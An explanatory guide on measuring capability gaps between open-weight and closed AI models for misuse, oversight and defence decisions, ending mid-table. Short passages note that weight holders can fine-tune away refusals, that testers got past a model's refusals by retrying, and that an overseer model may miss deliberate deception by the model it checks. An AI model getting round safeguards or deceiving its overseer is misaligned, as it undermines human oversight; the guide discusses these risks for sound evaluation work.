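# How to Measure Capability Gaps Between AI Systems for Risk Decisions

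## What a capability gap is, and the decisions that rest on it

A capability gap is the difference between what two AI systems can do on stated tasks, under stated conditions, at a stated date. In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, that its new model, V4 Pro, was about three to six months behind the leading American systems. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated the gap at about eight months using its own tests, and about two months using DeepSeek's published scores.

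The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count and which American model V4 Pro matched on them. It matters because people use figures like these to make decisions. Developers consider them before publishing a model's parameters, governments consider them when deciding whether to restrict access to a model, and security teams use them to plan how quickly to fix their systems. A company that uses one AI model to check another's work also relies on a judgement about how much their capabilities differ.

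### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. PortBench, for example, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. An index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that users can reach only through an interface its developer controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", and its standard definition requires a model to come with its data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined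 sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse of a model: training it to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, monitoring accounts, and deciding who gets access. They are the main reason the difference between open and closed models matters for risk. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone who holds the weights can switch off filters that sit outside the model. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing or picks up harmful skills. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. When V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times. Safeguards can also fail when they stay in place. According to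 the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers could get past them about half the time when they had ten attempts.

The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given date. Careful writers specify whether this includes unreleased systems, which it usually doesn't. CAISI compares publicly released models. The research group Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable systems. A model "four months behind the frontier" is therefore four months behind the public frontier, and possibly further behind the systems that leading companies run internally.

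Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Any test score depends on how well the testers do this, as well as on the model. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to tune the tests to them.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Because uplift depends on how people perform, a benchmark run on the model alone cannot measure it directly.

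### Five things a gap depends on

Two people differ in height by the same amount whoever holds the tape. Two AI systems have no single difference of that kind. The gap between them depends on at least five things, and it helps to write them out:

G(A, B; task, budget, user, date)

A and B are the two systems. Budget covers computing, money, number of attempts and tools. User means who is working with the system and what access they have. The date determines which versions of each system exist.

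In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured two open-weight models against the same closed frontier on 3 December 2026. The best one overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Someone worried about what attackers can download needs the 93-day figure, since attackers can pick whichever model is strongest, while a company that will not run Chinese models needs the 177-day figure.

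The size of a capability gap can depend more on the task than on which two models are compared. In CAISI's evaluation, the gap between V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranged from zero to 39 percentage points. Both models solved 96% of the problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. GPT-5.5 led 96% to 90% on GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions), 78% to 44% on PortBench, and 71% to 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from only part of the set.

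The effect of a test's token budget is easier to overlook. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. If AISI had stopped the runs early, it would have found a negligible gap, or a slight one in GLM-5.2's favour.

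It is also unclear whether an equal budget should mean equal tokens or equal money. Both models had the same token budget, but at the developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore afford one run of Opus or about seventy of V4 Pro.

The gap also depends on who is using the models and what access they have. In most benchmark runs, a program gives the model its tasks and nobody helps. A human user can widen or narrow the gap. It may narrow because an expert supplies what the weaker model lacks, or because a beginner can't use what the stronger one offers. A closed model that refuses to help with hacking is a poor hacking tool for an ordinary account holder, but a very good one for a tester if the developer has turned off the safeguards. For someone the closed model refuses, an open-weight model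 can be more capable despite its lower score.

A published figure must either fix each of these five conditions at one value or average over many. Two estimates from 2026 show the difference.

| | Epoch AI: four months | AISI: four to seven months |
|---|---|---|
| The two systems | The best open-weight model of the day, against earlier frontier models | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, each against the closed models that performed like it |
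| Task | Averages over many benchmarks | Hacking only: 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks |
| Budget and tools | One score per model, whatever reasoning effort the runs used | Five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens on each short task; up to 100 million tokens per network run |
| User | None | None |
| Date | Averages over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Counts back from each open-weight model's release, in April or June 2026 |

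AISI's figure covers only hacking, and the institute says nobody should apply it to other abilities. It would serve a bank's security team better than Epoch AI's figure, which is an average over many tasks and may not hold for any one of them. An economist studying how quickly cheap AI catches up with expensive AI would probably prefer Epoch AI's broader figure. Neither figure measures what happens when a person uses the model.

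### Score gap and time lag

Published gaps also come in two main units, score and time. The score gap is the difference between an open-weight model's score and the best closed score when it was released. The time lag is how much later the open-weight model came out than the first closed model to score at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the lag as D − T, where D is the trailing model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had matched or beaten its score.

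This example shows how a score gap differs from a lag. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on 1 January, 110 on 1 April and 140 on 1 July, and an open-weight model comes out on 1 August with a score of 110. The score gap is 30 points. The lag is four months, because a closed model reached 110 on 1 April.

Now change one thing at a time:

- If the July model had scored only 115, the lag would still be four months, but the score gap would be 5 points.
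- If the open-weight model had scored 111, the score gap would be 29 points, almost what it was. No closed model passed 110 until July, though, so the lag would drop from four months to one.
- If nobody releases anything in August, the score gap on 1 September is still 30 points. Counted to that day, the lag has grown to five months.

The last case happens in practice. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Kimi had not become any worse by 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed.

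Converting between a time lag and a capability difference requires an assumption about how fast the frontier moves. Mozilla did this with data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the leading open-weight model can. If the doubling time were three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long. The difference in capability can therefore widen as progress speeds up, even if the lag stays the same.

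Points, by contrast, mean little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. Epoch AI reports its average gap as both four months and 8 points on its own index, and explains the 8 points as roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Three arguments that use gaps

Risk decisions rely on capability gaps mainly through three arguments. Each argument involves a different pair of systems, so a gap measured for one may be useless for another.

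**Misuse.** Attackers can already use search engines, textbooks, every open-weight model published so far, and perhaps the help of skilled friends. A new model adds danger only to the extent that it lets them do more, and this added danger is called the release's marginal risk. Developers and regulators therefore need to know how much more a given kind of attacker could do with the new model, under the safeguards that would actually apply, than with the best alternative already available. How far the new model trails the frontier is a separate question, because an open-weight model a year behind the best closed one could still be well ahead of anything the attacker could use freely before.

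**Oversight.** Here the gap is between a model and its overseer, the person or model that checks its work. When the overseer is also a model, both may be closed and belong to the same company, and the stronger one may be unreleased. Public estimates of the gap between open and closed models don't apply to such a pair. One side produces the work and the other looks for flaws in it, so comparing their scores on a single benchmark may be a poor guide to how well the overseer will catch problems. A reader can often spot a bad argument without being able to write a good one, but that is less reassuring if the writer is trying to hide the flaw. The question is how far an overseer can trail the model it checks, on a given kind of work, before it starts to miss errors or deliberate deception that would do serious harm.

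The **defensive advantage** argument compares what defenders can use now with what attackers will be able to use later, so the comparison needs two dates instead of one. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Their head start runs from the day they can use a capability to the day attackers can use it freely. Anyone relying on that head start has to ask how long it will last for defenders' current capabilities, and how much they can repair before it ends.

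A time lag measures how long ago the frontier reached the level of today's open-weight models, but the length of the head start depends on when open-weight models will reach today's frontier. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that the lag it reports, four to seven months, does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

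## Gaps in benchmark scores

The simplest way to state a capability gap is to subtract one system's benchmark score from another's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model, with four other models on nine tests. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview by 1.5 percentage points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 35.8 on the hacking test ExploitBench and 38.4 on PortBench. It led Mythos Preview by 2.8 points on SMT 2025, a set of 58 competition mathematics problems.

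Some of these gaps may be due to chance. CAISI reports each score with a standard error, roughly how far the score would typically stray by chance. Combining the two models' errors gives a standard error for the gap of about 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, 3.6 on SMT 2025 and 5.1 on PortBench. Chance could easily account for GLM-5.2's deficit in science and its lead in mathematics, but not for the 38-point gap on PortBench.

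The size of the error also depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Among the models NIST tested on GPQA Diamond, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Accuracy on the wider population usually matters more for a risk decision, because an attacker's problems won't be the exact questions in the benchmark.

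### Saturation

All five models in CAISI's table scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond and on the three mathematics tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, so a perfect score would have beaten it by only 8.6 points. When scores are this high, the gap between models is almost certain to be small, even if their abilities differ widely on other tasks.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. That score can be below 100% if the answer key contains errors. They call it stagnation when the top models cluster well below that score, and a new kind of model may then widen the gaps between scores again.

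They measure this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is near 1 when the top models' scores are indistinguishable and near 0 when they clearly differ. Applying the formula to the five models in CAISI's table gives 0.84 for SMT 2025 and 0.003 for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

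Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those curated by experts were less likely to be. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence for this is weak. The saturation labels also depend on the researchers' choice to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which is meant to stop very large tests from dominating. If they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks would stay in the same band on their five-band scale, though the ranking from least to most saturated would barely change.

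### From percentages to odds

Failures are more informative than successes near the top of the scale. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the job without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 13%. A gap of one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore mean a large difference on long tasks.

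Failure rates have the opposite weakness. At the bottom of the scale, a model that solves 2% of tasks fails almost as often as one that solves 1%, though it solves twice as many. Odds show such differences at both ends of the scale. They are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), so a 75% chance of success means odds of 3 and a 99% chance means odds of 99.

This table compares the two models in all three ways. A ratio above 1 favours Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and PortBench give partial credit, so their scores are not chances of success, and the table leaves out their ratios.

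| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Mythos lead, points | GLM failures ÷ Mythos failures | Mythos odds ÷ GLM odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 | – | – |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 | – | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 26.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
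| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.0% | −2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Mythos Preview's lead on the hacking challenges is nearly twice its lead on software repairs in points, but about the same in odds. The 0.9-point lead on OTIS AIME 2025 also works out to 2.8 times the odds, but that figure means very little. The test has 30 problems, so 0.9 points is about a quarter of one problem each time a model takes it. Near 100%, odds magnify small differences in score, including those caused by noise.

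### CAISI's scale

CAISI also combines the tests by fitting one statistical model to all the results. Its method, item response theory (IRT), comes from research on school exams, where it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from who answered what. In CAISI's version, each AI model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

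p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model's odds of success on a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities. The more able model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

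CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess ratings. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference of 460 points means 10^(460/400), or about 14 times the odds. How that looks in percentages depends on the difficulty of the task:

| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance that V4 Pro solves it | Difference in points |
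|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.5% | 11.5 |
| 90% | 39% | 51 |
| 79% | 21% | 58 |
| 50% | 7% | 43 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 9 |

The spread of task difficulty affects the score gap as much as the average difficulty does. If GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving every task on a benchmark, it would score 50% and V4 Pro would score 7%. If GPT-5.5 instead had a 99% chance on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, it would still score 50%, but V4 Pro would score 44%. The gap would shrink from 43 points to 6 even though the models' abilities were the same.

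This is one reason the individual tests in CAISI's May table show odds ratios well below 14. The ratio is about 5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. The figure of 14 applies to a single task that both models attempt, so reading it as the ratio between two benchmark scores exaggerates the gap. The figure is also uncertain, because each ability estimate has a 95% margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the ratio could plausibly be from 11 to 18.

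CAISI says it chose the one-parameter IRT model because it is simple and predicts well. If two AI models try the same tasks, their estimated abilities under this model depend only on how many tasks each one solves, not on which ones. *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this convenient property the sufficiency of sum scores. More complex versions of IRT let some tasks separate strong from weak AI models more sharply than others. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can then receive different abilities because they failed on different questions. An IRT ability therefore depends partly on the formula, so scores from different versions are not interchangeable.

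### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have been tested on only a few of the available benchmarks, and rarely the same ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To fill the gaps, they linked benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Suppose models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one. B's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, which is enough to place A and C on the same scale.

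Their formula resembles CAISI's, but works with a model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the index, paid for the paper and employs two of the authors, but Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

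Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. The same ECI gap therefore corresponds to different odds ratios on different benchmarks. At those slopes, the average 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 corresponds to about 1.9 times the odds of success on WeirdML and 5.4 times on ARC-AGI.

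The units are a convention. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, so it would make no sense to call a model with a score of 165 "10% more capable" than GPT-5.

Epoch AI's formula limits the effect of saturation because scores near 0% or 100% barely affect the estimate of a model's capability. Epoch AI also excludes models without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The uncertainty is still considerable. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8). The overlap between these intervals doesn't mean the models are equal, but it is a reason not to base a decision on a difference of two or three points.

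### The Artificial Analysis index

The testing company Artificial Analysis takes a more direct approach. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company divides the tests into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%, and sets the weights within each category by hand. For example, a test of long office projects counts for 15%, and a test of questions about long PDF documents counts for 5%.

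The company does not estimate how hard each test is. An extra percentage point adds the same amount to the index whether a model goes from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%. One component, the score for office projects, is an Elo rating rather than a percentage. It is calculated from comparisons between models' work, and the company converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

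An average like this is easy to check, and every model is run on the same tests under the same conditions. But very different models can have the same total. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

The company also replaces tests as models master them, so a gap applies to only one version of the index. On version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44, but that 11-point gap cannot be compared with a gap on version 5. Even a minor update can change scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, scores rose slightly, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

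### Does one ability explain the scores?

CAISI's scale and the ECI both assume that capability can be represented by a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. For a risk decision, the size of the error it introduces is what matters.

CAISI's own results contradict the assumption. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, so it should have about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving each task. It did beat V4 Pro on PortBench (60% to 44%), the hacking challenges (46% to 32%) and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (63% to 46%). But V4 Pro was ahead on all three mathematics tests, by 97% to 92%, 96% to 95% and 96% to 94%. These leads are small and the tests have few problems, so I would not conclude that V4 Pro is better at mathematics.

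 The harder fact to explain is that Opus 4.6's threefold advantage is missing from mathematics altogether.

Rankings can differ even within one field, such as hacking. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The second difference is small enough to be chance, but even if it is, Mythos Preview's large lead on the first test did not appear on the second.

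Defenders of a single scale can reply that it predicts most scores well. Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which uses different data, reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

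These results support using a general index as a first guess about a task nobody has tested, but they give weaker support for using it to compare two current rival models. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test because the newer ones are better at nearly everything, which raises the correlations. Most risk decisions concern models released within months of each other, where the general trend helps least in predicting scores and each developer's priorities matter most.

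Those priorities are visible in the data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a search for patterns in scores that general capability doesn't explain. The largest was a tendency to do well at tasks that require many actions with tools, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed it most were all Anthropic's Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Ho and colleagues' observation that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding test and fell short on one that uses images.

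The same Epoch AI article sets out two explanations for the general factor. There may be one underlying ability that improves everything when it improves, or many separate abilities that developers raise together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters when a developer stops working on one ability or removes it on purpose. If the abilities are separate, a model could stay near the frontier on a general index while falling far behind at hacking, or the reverse.

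The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend.

### How the choice of tests changes the gap

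The choice of tests can determine the size of the measured gap, because no single ability explains all the scores. In CAISI's table, Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 averages 28.7 points on the four hacking and software tests but 2.1 points on the five science and mathematics tests. The average lead is 13.9 points across all nine tests, or 15.6 if each of the four fields is given equal weight.

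When CAISI fitted its scale in May, it gave equal weight to each of five fields and to each benchmark within a field. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks it listed, so it counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests combined. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick those that favoured one side. It still had to decide whether abstract reasoning should count as much as mathematics, and there is no neutral way to decide that.

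An index can also weight some questions more heavily without anyone noticing. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles the weight of its questions in their method, without adding any information. A field with many published benchmarks can dominate an index in the same way.

A general index may also barely cover some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate hacking version. Epoch AI scales the versions for different fields to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than mathematical ability.

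Developers respond to the choice of tests too. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese developers can keep up on the Artificial Analysis index as long as they can buy or build training tasks that resemble its tests. He presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, but he also calls their models genuinely strong. He says that open-weight models are very far behind on two less typical tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but do unexpectedly well on many other obscure ones. The next section covers whether private and public tests give different results, because that question matters most for estimates in months.

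### The 2.7% gap in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead as of March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that China had nearly closed the gap in "AI bot performance".

The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

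That percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero on this kind of rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave every predicted vote unchanged but reduce the percentage gap to 1.6%. The AI Index reports one 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in its main text. Dividing by the higher rating gives the first figure, and dividing by the lower rating gives the second.

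Under the standard chess formula, the 39-point gap means that voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56 times in 100, leaving ties aside. This is useful to a company choosing a chatbot for the public, but it is much weaker evidence about what the models can do. Two models may both answer an everyday question well and still differ greatly on hard problems, and a voter may miss a mistake that only an expert would notice. The AI Index used ratings that Arena had adjusted for answer style, which addresses only part of the problem.

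The report itself cautions that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. It cites research suggesting that developers can gain an advantage by privately testing several versions of a model, and that training on Arena data can raise a model's results there.

Weeks after the March ratings, CAISI compared the same American model, Opus 4.6, with a different Chinese one, V4 Pro. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale also means tenfold odds, but of solving a task rather than winning a vote. Opus 4.6 led by 199 points, or about three times the odds, compared with 1.25 times in the Arena votes.

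## Gaps stated as months behind

When DeepSeek published V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, estimates of its lag ran from about two months to about eight.

### Three figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, not DeepSeek, inferred the two-month figure from the benchmark table in DeepSeek's technical report, where V4 Pro looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those models had come out 78 and 50 days earlier. The table supports this comparison, but the results vary by test. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 tests that list a score for both, with its biggest leads in olympiad mathematics and factual recall. It trails on the other 13, but by less than two percentage points on eight of them.

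*DeepSeek-V4* estimates a gap of three to six months after comparing models on reasoning benchmarks alone, so the estimate covers less than people usually assume. On those benchmarks, V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. DeepSeek says these results suggest the three-to-six-month range but shows no calculation. On one test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead of V4 Pro, 75.6% to 57.9%.

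CAISI estimated the gap at eight months by matching V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. DeepSeek had no access to one of CAISI's tests, the private PortBench, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions were semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI also fixed its set of tests in advance, which a developer writing its own report doesn't have to do. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek hid bad results, but a reader of its table can't tell which tests, if any, it ran and left out.

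CAISI's results split cleanly into two groups:

| CAISI's tests | V4 Pro, average | Opus 4.6, average |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierScience, GPQA Diamond and three mathematics contests | 88% | 87% |
| PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 41% | 56% |

Based on the first row alone, V4 Pro would seem level with a model 11 weeks old, much as it does in DeepSeek's table. The longer lag comes almost entirely from the three tests in the second row.

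### Objections to the eight-month figure

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) objects to exactly those three tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking set and estimated the rest. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI's scoring on ARC-AGI-2 differs from the public leaderboard's.

The last point is the weakest, because CAISI scored every model on ARC-AGI-2 the same way, and changing the scoring rule probably wouldn't create a 17-point gap between two of them. The estimated hacking score is a real weakness, which CAISI discloses. PortBench's secrecy is harder to judge, because it keeps the tasks out of training data but also prevents anyone else from checking the result.

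Dropping the three tests would not give a neutral answer either. On four of the remaining six, both models score about 90% or higher, which leaves little room for a gap to show. On the other two, which do leave room, V4 Pro was two points ahead in science and five points behind in software repairs. So V4 Pro doesn't fall behind on every hard test, and the size of its lag depends heavily on which hard tests are included.

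Brand and Lambert's second objection is to the test setup. CAISI gave each model a simple loop with command-line access and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. They argue that setups like this make it look as though models can't yet port applications between programming languages, even though Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, has moved from Zig to Rust with a million changed lines.

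That is a good reason to think the scores are too low, but the gap changes only if the simple setup lowers V4 Pro's scores more than it lowers the American models' scores. Brand and Lambert don't show that it does. DeepSeek's own coding tests also used a simple setup, with a command line and a file editor. CAISI says it kept budgets and agent software the same across models, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to rule out configuration errors. That check is good evidence that the question-answering tests were configured correctly, but little evidence about long tasks with tools.

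Critics also point to other indexes. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, which puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at three to seven months since early 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap between American and Chinese models widens on CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. The article adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but offers no evidence that this affected the tests.

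The top of Epoch AI's range is only a month short of CAISI's figure, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure for V4 Pro because Epoch AI's spring 2026 data contain no index score for the model. Brand and Lambert partly disagree about the gap. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

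Two months later the same disagreement came up over GLM-5.2. Its developer placed it between Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and well behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's estimate of the lag therefore fell from eight months in April to six in June. Some of that drop may come from a change in the tests, since the new list left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench.

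### How to compute a lag

Most published lags come from matching scores on an index. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score of 337. Raschka used the same method for other models on the day their weights came out, and found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

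The other method measures the lag at many separate score thresholds. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set a threshold at roughly every five percentage points on each one and measured the time from when the first closed model passed it to when the first open-weight model did. It then averaged about 110 of these lags.

The two methods can give different lags for the same model. For example, if the best open-weight score on a test jumps from 20% to 40% in one release, the new model passes the 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% thresholds on the same day. Closed models may have passed the lowest of these many months before the highest. Matching scores measures only the lag at 40%, while the threshold method also counts the longer lags at the lower thresholds. The researchers limited this effect by counting each pair of models only once per benchmark.

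Both methods also need a rule for deciding whether a model that scores slightly lower has caught up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). It counted an open-weight model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126, and Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model at the time. Under Raschka's rule, the same Llama model was 71 days behind.

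For January to May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months. This isn't good evidence that the gap had grown, because four months is well within the interval around the earlier estimate and the procedure had changed. For each day, Epoch AI now takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To decide that, it draws new samples from its benchmark scores, refits the index each time and counts the open-weight model as caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose from four months to six.

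Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6, shows how much these rules matter. All the scores and dates in this table are from Epoch AI, but the third row is based on the assumption that the model's 2.6-point deficit is within the margin of error.

| Rule | Model used | Clock starts | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the release of a former leader it has just overtaken | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
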